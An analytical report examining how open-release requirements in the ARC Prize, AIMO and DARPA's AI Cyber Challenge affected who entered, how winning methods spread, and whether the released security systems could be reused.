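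The delay DARPA built into the schedule mattered more than a delay of a few weeks would have. Teams had to submit their semifinal systems by 15 July 2024, but the rules let them keep those systems private until after the final. Earlier release could have given defenders working but less capable tools more than a year sooner. It would also have let each finalist's rivals read its code during the last year of the contest.

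## Who entered and who stayed out

MindsAI's refusal is on record because the team first entered and scored well. A company that never intends to publish can stay out, and then nobody learns how well it would have done. If contests lose good methods because of release conditions, much of that loss probably comes from companies that never enter, and it is harder to see.

### Turnout

Teams were willing to enter all three contests. The 2025 ARC Prize had 1,455 teams and 15,154 submissions, which ARC Prize calls "nearly identical" to 2024. AIMO's second progress prize drew more than 2,000 teams. AIxCC was far smaller; Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants, seven of which reached the final. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reports 90, which may include teams that registered but never submitted a working system.

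In 2026 the ARC Prize grew almost sixfold. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reports 8,466 teams and 98,208 submissions across the two Kaggle contests. The team count may include some teams twice, since Tufa Labs, Frieder and others competed in both puzzle tracks. The paper track grew faster, from 47 papers in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026.

These figures can't show whether release conditions put people off, because no contest has run the same problem with and without the condition, and the contests differ in too many other ways. For example, anyone with a Kaggle account can copy a template and soon have an ARC entry running, while an AIxCC team needed at least one US citizen or permanent resident, a paper setting out its technical approach, and a system that could repair real programs unaided.

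AIxCC offers little basis for comparing entry before and after its open-source rule changed. Release was voluntary at the launch, but DARPA opened general registration only on 13 December 2023, the same day it issued its second revision of the open-source requirement. Hardly any team can have signed up under the voluntary version.

The ARC Prize comes closer to testing whether release requirements deter entrants. In 2025 it began requiring teams to publish their work before receiving a final score, and turnout stayed the same. This is mild evidence against a large deterrent effect, at least among the sort of people who enter Kaggle contests. However, the organisers also introduced much harder puzzles that year, which may have attracted some teams while the stricter rule drove others away.

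The growth in 2026 is no easier to interpret. The condition still applied, but there was a second puzzle track and $2 million on offer. ARC Prize also promised the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize to the top scorer, because it was the last year for those puzzles. Better open models must have helped too. The only safe conclusion is that the condition didn't prevent rapid growth.

The number of teams that enter is a poor measure of what a contest loses by requiring release. The requirement matters most to the few teams whose methods are valuable if kept private. If ten such teams had stayed out of the 2025 ARC Prize, turnout would have been less than 1% lower, and nobody would have noticed. Most teams that do enter presumably expect to gain by publishing, so a good record of compliance among winners is weak evidence about teams that stayed out.

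### The leading teams

The top five in the 2025 ARC Prize included both company teams and independents. NVARC, which IntuitionLabs lists as an Nvidia team, won with 24.03%. The next four were the ARChitects, MindsAI, an entrant listed only as Lonnie, and Guillermo Barbadillo.

Small entrants did well again in 2026. Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with a score of 91.25% and came second to Tufa Labs on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder's entry scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards.

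People with very little computing power can compete in the paper track. Jolicoeur-Martineau won first prize in 2025 for a network with 7 million weights, about 1/17,000 the size of gpt-oss-120b. Liao and Gu, who came third, used 76,000 weights and needed about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card, according to ARC Prize. Academic researchers build careers on publishing this kind of work, so the release condition requires little that they would not have done anyway.

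Nvidia's participation needs a different explanation, since a first prize of $25,000 can hardly matter to it. Its staff were on the winning team in both AIMO's second contest and that year's ARC Prize. Nvidia sells the chips on which people train and run models, so publishing a winning method may help its main business by letting more organisations run a good model themselves. This is an inference from how the company makes money, but it would explain why Nvidia competes under rules that other large firms avoid.

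Zhang and colleagues class three of the seven AIxCC finalists as industry teams (Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse) and three as academic (Fuzzing Brain, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug). Team Atlanta, the winner, was mixed. The industry teams came second, third and seventh, and the academic teams came fourth to sixth.

Fuzzing Brain came fourth even though AI wrote more than 90% of its code. A team that can build a competitive system this way may have less to lose by publishing, because a rival could produce something similar without seeing the code. If so, keeping an ordinary contest entry private should become less valuable as AI gets better at programming, and teams should find release conditions easier to accept. This would not apply to entries whose value lies in costly training or unusual data.

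### Closed models tested outside the contests

No frontier laboratory, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, is among the winners of the three contests, though some were involved in other ways. In AIxCC, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for their models, according to CyberScoop. In the ARC Prize, the official template used OpenAI's open model, and Frieder ran a Chinese open model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

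AIxCC's partners could not have entered even if they had been willing to publish, because DARPA's rules barred any organisation that had signed a cooperative research agreement to support the contest, along with its employees acting as part of their jobs. The rule makes sense for suppliers who might otherwise compete against their own customers. The partners' absence is therefore no evidence about whether the release condition deterred them.

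ARC Prize measures closed models separately. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reported ARC-AGI scores in their model documentation. A laboratory can therefore get much of the publicity of a good result without publishing anything about how its model works.

OpenAI evidently cares about these scores. After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, the company published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder, the model scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI reran the test with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

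By September 2026 ARC Prize was publishing results both from its standard setup and with a "provider adapter". It reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with the adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the standard run. Both amounts are hundreds of times the roughly $50 of computing that ARC Prize allowed a contest entry in 2025, although that entry was solving a different kind of puzzle.

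AIMO and OpenAI made a similar comparison in March 2025, when they tested OpenAI's o3-preview model on problems from the second contest. The contest's hardware limit and release condition did not apply to the model, so the 16-problem gap between commercial models and the best Kaggle entry does not measure how much either rule lowered scores.

The table compares the best contest results with closed-model results from about the same time. The ARC comparisons are approximate because ARC Prize scores contest entries on its fully private puzzles and closed models on its semi-private set.

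| Test | Best contest entry | Closed model outside the contest |
|---|---|---|
| AIMO second contest, 2025 | 34 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| ARC-AGI-2, late 2025 | 24.03% (NVARC) | 54% (Gemini 3 Pro with added software) |
| ARC-AGI-2, late 2026 | 91.25% (Fields Model) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, late 2026 | 72.56% (Tufa Labs) | 81.2% standard (Claude Fable 5.2); 100% with adapter (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The 95.8% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal gives the closed-model scores for ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-2, the gap between the contest's open systems and the best closed ones shrank from about 30 points in 2025 to less than five a year later. It shrank partly because scores can't go above 100%, and Fields Model still failed about twice the share of puzzles that GPT-6.2 did. Even so, the contest now produces an open system close to the best closed ones on this test, so the public loses less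 from the laboratories' absence than it did before.

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 depends on which closed-model result is used. The adapter score seems the better comparison to methods in the contest, because entrants also choose how their programs store and recall information. Frieder's agents, for instance, write confirmed and rejected rules to files they can consult later. By the adapter score, the closed models were still more than 27 points ahead.

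### The internet ban and the release condition

The open-source release requirement and ARC Prize's ban on internet access during scoring keep closed models from winning an ARC prize. The ban also helps keep the hidden puzzles secret, because a program that sends a puzzle to a company's computers reveals it to that company. ARC Prize acknowledges that its semi-private set carries some risk of leakage for this reason.

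The start-up Poetiq provides the best evidence for separating the effect of the release condition from that of the limits on internet access and computing. In late 2025 it built software that makes Gemini 3 Pro propose answers, check them and try again. This raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq published the software, and ARC Prize verified the result. The company was evidently willing to release its own work, but a system that depended on Gemini could not run on Kaggle. It would also have been far too expensive for the contest, in which NVARC spent about $0.20 per puzzle. Dropping the release condition would change nothing for a firm like this, because the internet ban and the computing limit would still keep its system out.

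Either rule alone would probably exclude a frontier laboratory's best model. If ARC Prize dropped the release condition but kept the ban, the laboratory would still have to copy its most valuable weights onto Kaggle, which Google owns, and make the model run within Kaggle's limits. In 2026, those limits were four modest graphics cards for twelve hours on one track and a single larger card for nine hours on the other. Frieder had to shrink an open model considerably to fit Kaggle's limits.

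If ARC Prize allowed internet access but required winners to publish everything, including the model, no laboratory would give away its main product for a prize of this size. Commercial models would appear in the contest only if the rules both allowed internet access and exempted those models from release, as in AIxCC.

It isn't possible to say how much each rule contributes to the laboratories' absence, so it is more useful to ask which rule a given entrant would need changed. The release condition is decisive for a team with a private method that already runs offline on a small machine. MindsAI in 2024 is the only clear example among the leading teams, though there may be others that never entered. OpenAI could submit a system based on one of its open models without revealing much that is secret, but a modest prize gives it little reason to spend its researchers' time that way.

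### AIMO's grand prize

AIMO's $5 million grand prize is the largest single award in these contests and appears to remain unclaimed. AIMO announced another contest in June 2026, almost a year after closed models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal standard. Reaching that standard has since become less remarkable. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported a perfect score on that year's olympiad problems, according to Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

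The laboratories very likely value secrecy at more than $5 million, but the unclaimed prize doesn't prove it, because even a laboratory willing to publish would have had trouble finding a suitable contest to enter. A good result at the olympiad doesn't count, since the winner must reach the gold standard in a contest that AIMO approves. The Kaggle contests exclude closed models, and the June 2026 contest admits only fully open base models, none of which come from these companies.

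Openness is also no longer an obstacle for every strong system. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes a system that its makers have already published, so the sharing protocol would require almost nothing more of them. They would still have to win under AIMO's conditions. If an open system does win the grand prize, the release condition will have worked mainly by reserving the money for people willing to publish, while the closed laboratories showed several years earlier that the goal was within reach.

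### What AIxCC offered companies

DARPA wanted security companies to enter and made the early stages easier for them. The early $1 million prizes for small businesses, which did not require winners to release code, made up almost a quarter of the planned prize money. This small-business track replaced a previous funded track in December 2023.

Companies applied with a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages on the system they proposed to build. DARPA gave 35% of the marks for evidence that the idea was feasible and another 35% for the technical approach. The abstract, the open-source plan and the overall quality of the proposal were worth 10% each. A company with a poor open-source plan could still score up to 90%, so the plan was unlikely to decide the outcome unless the contest was close. The requirement probably mattered more because it made applicants think early about licences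 and which parts of their systems would be exempt.

The arrangement made entering less risky. A small company could use the $1 million to build its system, compete in the semifinal, and see how the system performed against the other teams before deciding whether to publish it in exchange for another $2 million and a place in the final. DARPA risked paying for systems that the public would never see, but it could attract companies that were not yet sure what their technology was worth.

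DARPA could let companies see a result first because its next payment was much larger than any award ARC Prize offered for a top score. ARC Prize did nearly the opposite in 2025.

The winning companies still saw commercial prospects in technology they had to release as open source. Representatives of Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Theori told CyberScoop that they planned to put most of the prize money into further research and development, or to explore ways to commercialise the technology. These were only intentions, stated on the day of the results, but they are plausible because a customer may prefer to pay experts to install and maintain a complicated security system even when its code is free. DARPA added to the incentive by offering a further $1.4 million to participants who could show that their technology was in use in critical infrastructure.

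## How winning methods spread in the ARC and AIMO contests

The ARC Prize and AIMO have both run several times, so readers can look for each year's published work in the next year's winning systems. The 2025 ARC winner is the clearest case, since it openly built on the 2024 winner. The link from 2025 to 2026 is weaker, although scores rose far more that year.

The table gives the top ARC scores on hidden puzzles. The scores up to 2024 come from *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025).

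| Contest year | Puzzles | Top scorer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | icecuber | 20% |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI | 33% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI (unpublished) | 55.5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects (published) | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model | 91.25% |

Scores fell in 2025 because the puzzles got harder. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), compares seven systems that ran on both the old and new puzzles. Each lost between 23% and 77% of its earlier score, and MindsAI lost the most. A team that reran a 2024 program unchanged in 2025 would have done badly, so teams that reused earlier work had to improve it.

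### From the ARChitects to NVARC

The main method that passed from 2024 to 2025 was test-time training, which MindsAI used to train its model further on each puzzle during the contest run. Each puzzle has only about three example pairs to learn from, so the program makes more by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping their colours. Applying the same change throughout a puzzle produces a new puzzle with essentially the same rule. A grid has eight orientations, so three pairs become 24 before any recolouring. According to Chollet and colleagues, no system that predicted answer grids directly scored above 11% on the 2024 puzzles without test-time training.

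The ARChitects combined this with two ideas for choosing an answer. The first is a depth-first search that produces a short list of candidate grids. The model writes a grid one cell at a time and gives a probability to each possible colour. The program follows the likely continuations and abandons partial grids that become too improbable.

The second idea, which they call a product of experts, is a way to rank that list. The program shows the model each candidate in several rotated or recoloured versions and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns. This favours candidates that look plausible in every version, as a correct answer should. A wrong answer often looks plausible only because of how the program happened to present the puzzle. For example, if one candidate gets 0.9 in one version and 0.1 in another, while a second gets 0.5 in both, the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the second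 ranks higher.

The 2025 winner, NVARC, reused this work fairly directly. It lists three components in its published code: a pipeline for generating artificial puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' system, and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the 7-million-weight network that won that year's paper prize. NVARC replaced the ARChitects' 8-billion-weight base model with Qwen3-4B, which is half the size.

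The artificial puzzles were probably NVARC's most important addition. NVIDIA explains that models that reason at length were too slow for Kaggle's time limit. The team therefore used large open models to invent puzzles before the contest run, and trained the small model on them. NVARC released 103,000 of these puzzles and 3.2 million altered copies, so anyone building on the system could skip the compute-intensive step of generating them.

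TRM starts with a guess at the answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers, and revises them up to 16 times. It reached NVARC through a paper that Jolicoeur-Martineau posted in October 2025, less than a month before the contest closed, so NVARC must have adapted it within weeks. ARC Prize mentions only the ARChitects' system and the synthetic data in its short account of NVARC's entry, which suggests that TRM contributed less to the score.

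The main borrowing took a little under a year. The ARChitects had to publish by 24 November 2024, and NVARC's winning entry was complete by 3 November 2025. Others started sooner. Guillermo Barbadillo, who came second in 2024, keeps a public work log under the name ironbar. The entry for 7 April 2025, 12 days into the new contest, is titled *Iteration 3. Ideal test-time training setup*. It describes changing the ARChitects' code to train a separate model for each puzzle instead of one model for all of them. Barbadillo doubted that the 2024 solution could solve ARC but thought efficient training on each puzzle was "very likely a part of this year solution".

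Barbadillo, the earlier runner-up, dropped at least part of an original approach to work from the winner's code, as the organisers had hoped. Barbadillo finished only fifth, with 6.53%.

Publishing their method may have hurt the ARChitects in the 2025 contest. They spent the first half of the contest improving their old method as far as they could, then switched to a masked diffusion model, which fills in a whole grid over several passes rather than cell by cell. They finished second with 16.53%, behind a team of Nvidia staff that had started from the ARChitects' own release, and received $10,000 instead of $25,000. They might have lost to the Nvidia team anyway, but their result is the best example of why a leading team has reason to worry about publishing.

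### What others did with NVARC's system

AlexNot is the clearest example of reuse, because its makers added something quite different to a finished system. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot as a solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and favors those that describe the examples most compactly. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search.

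AlexNot alone scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, or 16 out of 120. It needs about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle and finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest machines. That left nearly all of the 12-hour allowance for NVARC's system. Together, the two scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

NVARC's 24.03% and the combined solver's score come from different hidden sets, so the 7.5-point difference can't simply be credited to AlexNot. As a rough check, suppose NVARC and AlexNot would have scored 24% and 13% on the same puzzles. Together they would get 24% if AlexNot solved nothing new and 37% if they never solved the same puzzle. The actual result is a little over halfway between, so the two seem to have quite different strengths. This fits what Chollet and colleagues observed earlier, that searching for programs and predicting grids directly solve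 "significantly distinct sets of tasks". They also note that all the entries from the 2020 contest combined would have scored 49%, while the best single entry scored 20%.

A team can combine solvers this way only if it has the whole system. Case and Danger could have learned from a paper about NVARC how to train a similar model, but they would have needed the computing power to do it, and their own contribution runs on cheap processors. They released AlexNot under CC0, so the next team can combine it with other solvers.

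NVARC's weights and code were still in use a year after release. The paper *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (November 2026) keeps the five steps of NVARC's pipeline, runs the released model as a baseline and trains its own versions. It reports that NVARC had cut the model's vocabulary to 16 symbols (the ten colours and a few markers).

### Smaller pieces, and a failure

Some of the most durable releases were not winning systems. Michael Hodel's Re-ARC is a set of programs that generate unlimited new examples for the 400 original ARC training puzzles. He published it in April 2024, two months before the first ARC Prize opened, so no release condition applied. Several 2024 entrants needed extra data for test-time training, and Chollet and colleagues name Re-ARC as one of the main sources.

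More than two years later, *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) extended Re-ARC, which already covered 391 of the 1,000 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 training set. To make the larger Re-ARC2, the researchers gave a coding agent Hodel's programs as a reference and had it write two programs for each puzzle, one to generate examples and another to check them. Because Re-ARC was public, the researchers could also run the same checks on its original 400 puzzles, and they found possible errors in 27.

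Other people also improved TRM. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), R. McGovern points out that the original method needed far more computing than the contest allowed. McGovern therefore trained the network beforehand on 1,280 public puzzles, for 48 hours on four H100 graphics cards, and then adapted it to the hidden puzzles within the limit. A later set of weights from Trelis, *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, was trained for twice as long, with Re-ARC's examples added, and scored about 15% on the public evaluation puzzles, up from about 8%.

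Other borrowed methods led nowhere. SOAR, which won second prize for papers in 2025, has a language model write candidate programs and then trains the model on its own attempts. It had worked well on ARC-AGI-1. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, recounts three months of experiments that included extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2. The final score was 1.67%. Failures like this seldom appear in papers, so a list of successful reuse probably makes released methods look more useful than they are. (Trelis published its training scripts and data anyway, which may at least save someone else the three months.)

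### Numina and NemoSkills

In AIMO, winners' datasets have spread more widely than their models. Numina won the first contest in 2024 by fine-tuning DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its model alternated between written reasoning and short Python programs, a technique called ToRA that Microsoft researchers and others had published in 2023. Numina released the model in July 2024 along with about 860,000 problems and worked solutions.

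Other developers were using the data within months. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI included about 64,000 of Numina's examples in the training mix for Tülu 3, and it used a version of that mix for its OLMo 2 chat models. In early 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 to train s1, a reasoning model. About half of the pool came from Numina's collection. Around the same time, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used Numina's problems for OpenR1-Math-220k, a set of solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 model. Hugging Face's reuse was less independent, because its staff had worked on Numina's winning entry.

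NemoSkills, the 2025 winner, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Base, a newer and larger model, rather than Numina's. It collected its own problems, mostly from an online forum for competition mathematics, and used two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to generate 3.2 million long solutions. It released the dataset as OpenMathReasoning in April 2025. By July, Hugging Face had used it in the last stage of SmolLM3's main training.

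AIMO's latest contest allows three base-model families. Two of them, OLMo and SmolLM, include models trained partly on data from earlier AIMO winners, so contestants can build on some of the work that the first two contests paid for.

The winning weights did not stay in use as long. In the third contest, neither Nitarach's gpt-oss-120b nor the DeepSeek-trained Qwen3 model among the top three was a previous winner's model. A fine-tuned model is tied to its base model and soon becomes obsolete when a better base model appears, but developers can use a good set of problems to train any model.

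The two contests are also connected. According to Nvidia, NVARC prepared its puzzle data with NeMo Skills, the Nvidia toolkit from which the AIMO team took its name. Ivan Sorokin belonged to both winning teams. But this was one company using its own tools and staff, which it would have done without any release condition.

### Why ARC scores rose so fast in 2026

The winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose by 67 points between 2025 and 2026. The evidence suggests that at least most of the rise came from much better open base models, though ARC Prize's supporters might credit two years of open releases.

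Frieder's entry, a leading 2026 system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, worked very differently from NVARC's. Its agents write and test programs instead of predicting answer grids directly, as NVARC's models did, and a further agent revises their answers. Frieder's base model, before it was shrunk, had 44 times as many weights as NVARC's. That model, the Codex agent software and SGLang, which serves the model, all came from outside the contests.

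Writing and testing programs is an established approach in ARC. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and reached 42% on the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard that allowed commercial models. Trelis tried to solve ARC-AGI-2 by writing Python in 2025 and scored 1.67%. Frieder's agents took the same general approach a year later and scored more than 50 times as high. Frieder's system was better engineered in many ways, but the model writing the programs had also improved greatly, so engineering alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

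Two other 2026 results suggest how far teams could get without a stronger base model. AlexNot and NVARC's 2025 system together scored 31.53%. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. These scores are about 8 and 12 points above NVARC's winning score, while the 2026 winner's is about 67 points above it. If these results are a fair guide, older systems and small new models account for perhaps a sixth of the rise. This estimate is crude because the scores come from different hidden sets, and a technique that adds little to a weak model may add a lot to a strong one.

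ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize on the ARC-AGI-3 track, credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the game as an image. The third-placed entry included code for generating several possible moves and choosing among them, but that code was switched off in its best run. The second- and third-placed teams both started from ARC Prize's own template, so reuse of the organisers' code was more visible than reuse of any previous winner's code.

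The timing is also roughly what one would expect if open models trailed closed ones by some months and contestants adopted them quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, The Decoder described ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated, largely because of software built around commercial models. The contest's open systems caught up by November.

Base models may not account for all of the progress. Four teams passed 85%, and one system can't represent them all. Faisal attributes the year's progress partly to test-time adaptation, which includes test-time training, so the winners may owe more to earlier entries than Frieder's design suggests. Frieder also had to do a good deal of work to fit a strong base model on the contest's hardware. ARC Prize's report on the 2025 contest said that engineering had become the main obstacle to the accuracy target, and the 2026 results support that.

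Contest releases may also have improved the base models. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, which includes ARC's public puzzles and could include NVARC's 103,000 artificial ones. ARC Prize suspected in 2025 that models were benefiting from knowledge gained this way. OLMo's and SmolLM's developers documented their use of AIMO winners' data, but most companies don't publish their training data, so nobody can say how much contest releases have helped Qwen.

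Because the winning systems are public, someone could run Frieder's software with an open base model from 2025 to measure how much of the score depends on the newer model. Putting a 2026 model into NVARC's system is less practical, because retraining a model of that size on every puzzle would far exceed the time limit.

### Methods that spread without a release condition

Test-time training is ARC Prize's best example of an idea its contest made popular, but it began with a team that withheld its code. Chollet and colleagues first saw Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI use it in 2023. By the end of 2024, the ARChitects and a group led by Ekin Akyürek had built their own versions, and the ARChitects came within two points of MindsAI's score. Capable teams could evidently reproduce the method in about a year just from knowing that it worked.

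NVARC took about as long to improve on the ARChitects' published system as the ARChitects had taken to rebuild what MindsAI already had, so the release condition didn't obviously make the idea spread faster. But it did reduce the work the next team had to repeat, because NVARC could start from working code and put its effort into data. It also let people with fewer resources build on the work, such as Case and Danger, who could never have trained NVARC's model for a side experiment.

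Much of the other borrowed work came from people who would have published it anyway. Hodel released Re-ARC before the ARC Prize existed. TRM was based on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which its makers had released outside the contest. Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI released the base models for commercial reasons, and every later ARC or AIMO winner needed models like these. The release condition matters most for teams like the ARChitects and NVARC, whose complete systems were useful to others and might otherwise have stayed on private Kaggle accounts.

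## What happened to the AIxCC systems after release

Anyone could read, copy and change the seven AIxCC finalists' published code, but running it was much harder. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and deployment files of all seven systems and found that, more than half a year after the contest, the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams".

The full code of Atlantis, the winning system, is public, so secrecy was not the obstacle in that case. But DARPA's rules did not include a test of whether people outside the team could get a published system to work.

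### Three barriers

A CRS needs supporting software to distribute work among machines, pass results between components, track language model costs, and rebuild programs to check that repairs work. Each team built its own. Even the five teams that used LiteLLM to access the models each wrote their own budget tracking on top of it. This duplication makes the systems harder to maintain after release, because when a model provider changes its interface, someone has to update each system separately. A team that has moved on to other work may not do so.

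The systems also depended on a cloud environment that no longer existed. For the final, each team had its own machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud and wrote its software to start and manage them. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage, and it adds and removes machines through Azure during a run. Anyone with the complete code would have to rent and configure a similar cluster, and replace the links to the contest's servers, before trying Atlantis on even one project.

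Researchers also couldn't easily reuse one good component without the rest of its system. Chin and colleagues point out that a researcher who preferred Atlantis for finding flaws and Buttercup, Trail of Bits' system, for repairing them would have to rewrite part of one system inside the other. Case and Danger combined their ARC solver with NVARC's much more easily because both programs ran on the same Kaggle machine and read the same puzzle files.

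The contest's design probably made this worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, teams in the semifinal worked in a constrained common environment. For the final, the organisers gave each team a budget and let it manage its own Azure machines. This freedom presumably helped teams try ambitious designs, but it also let them build seven incompatible systems.

### How unusable they were

The table shows what Chin and colleagues found. The parts are container images, meaning packaged programs that a team builds separately and runs together.

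| System | Team and place in the final | Separately built parts | Running it on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta, 1st | 9 or more | Not possible as released |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits, 2nd | 14 or more | Standalone version issued later |
| RoboDuck | Theori, 3rd | 1 | Standalone version issued later |
| FuzzingBrain | Fuzzing Brain, 4th | 4 | Standalone version issued later |
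| Artiphishell | Shellphish, 5th | 53 | Guide to local use issued later |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug, 6th | 16 | Not possible as released |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse, 7th | 3 or more | Not possible as released |

"Largely unusable" is a fair description of Atlantis, BugBuster and Lacrosse, but it seems too strong for the three systems with standalone versions. Chin and colleagues argue that even a local version needs limits on memory, processor time and model spending, or several systems can't share a machine. That matters a great deal to a researcher comparing the systems, but less to a maintainer who only wants to run one.

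The researchers also had a stake in the study's conclusion. They work at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, several of them helped build Atlantis, and their paper introduces a remedy of their own. They based their judgement on the published files, not on a trial with new users. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, also writes that many of the systems relied on the contest's infrastructure, but that post announced that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) was adopting the same remedy. Still, the researchers rated their own winning system among the hardest to run.

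### Moving Atlantis to an ordinary machine

The remedy, OSS-CRS, is a common framework for running different systems. It supplies the infrastructure that each team had built separately. A user writes one settings file that lists the systems to run and limits the memory, processor time and model spending for each, then runs three commands to prepare the systems, build the target program and start the analysis. Components from different teams can exchange findings through shared folders. OSS-CRS accepts any project already set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service, which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects.

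Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding components into the framework. One took about a day of one person's time, another about three days and the last more than four. They dropped some secondary parts, including one that had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest. They also added a new component, built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to repair bugs.

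The total is a little over eight working days, which would cost a tiny fraction of the $6 million that Team Atlanta won in the semifinal and final. It leaves out the work of building OSS-CRS, and an outsider would have needed longer. But it suggests that the people who knew the code could have fixed much of the problem sooner, at modest cost, if someone had required or paid them to.

The researchers then ran the result on eight open-source projects, using one machine with 32 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. Each project got up to 24 hours and $50 of model use. In the final, Team Atlanta had spent an average of about $550 per project on model use. They found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded to the other six.

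This is good evidence that Atlantis can work without its old cloud, but weaker evidence that the framework suits the other finalists' systems, since Chin and colleagues had moved only their own. For projects outside OSS-Fuzz, someone must also write test programs first. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* describes the new version as compatible with laptops. The sample settings in the study specify nine cores and 32 gigabytes, which a good laptop has, but the runs that found the reported bugs used much more.

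### Findings since the contest

Later counts are larger. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and that maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. Fuzzing Brain found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36 of those. Maintainers had therefore confirmed or fixed a little over two thirds of each team's reports. 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 flaws in or around the Linux kernel and 10 in other software.

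Fuzzing Brain came fourth in the contest and has the longest list of the three. The teams put in different amounts of effort, so this doesn't show that its system is the best, but its design may have helped. Zhang and colleagues describe 23 strategies, each a standalone script with few dependencies. That simplicity helps a lot when someone has to install the system later, but a contest that ranks systems on a large cluster doesn't reward it.

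OpenSSF accepted OSS-CRS as a "sandbox" project in April 2026. It also hosts FuzzingBrain, which the team donated, and Woeste reports that it has accepted a third tool. Georgia Tech lists mentoring, working-group meetings and publicity as benefits of sandbox status, but not a salary for anyone to maintain the code.

### Who did the work and who paid

Mostly the original teams did it, and public agencies paid for a good part of it.

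The largest payment for use was DARPA's bonus pot of $1.4 million. Cybersecurity Dive reports that each finalist could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project, by finding and fixing flaws in important software. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and followed how they dealt with maintainers. When the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. (Given the limit per project, DARPA must have paid several teams for work on the same projects, or the number of projects was well above 30.)

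The bonus comes to $10,000 per flaw, and less than 3% of the contest's planned prize money. It clearly got the systems working on real software, but it paid each team to run its own system, so a team could earn the full $200,000 without making the code any easier for others to use. DARPA would have got many of the same fixes if the code had stayed private.

DARPA and the health agency ARPA-H also sponsored checking of the flaws that systems had found in real software during the contest. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which hired the security firm Ada Logics. According to Woeste, the firm reproduced all 27 candidate issues before anyone contacted the maintainers. Some turned out not to matter. For instance, the Apache POI project warns users to expect errors when it processes documents, so it doesn't treat such errors as security flaws.

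ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta also funded Zhang and colleagues' study of the contest. A university laboratory developed OSS-CRS with help from Microsoft staff, but without the support of a comparable public prize.

Theori sells a service based on its system, now called Xint. Trail of Bits works mainly on open-source software and has a partnership with the US Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices. Cybersecurity Dive calls this the biggest success with critical infrastructure so far. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for it, because device software usually comes as machine code and the contest had supplied source code. The team presumably drew more on its contest experience than on its published program.

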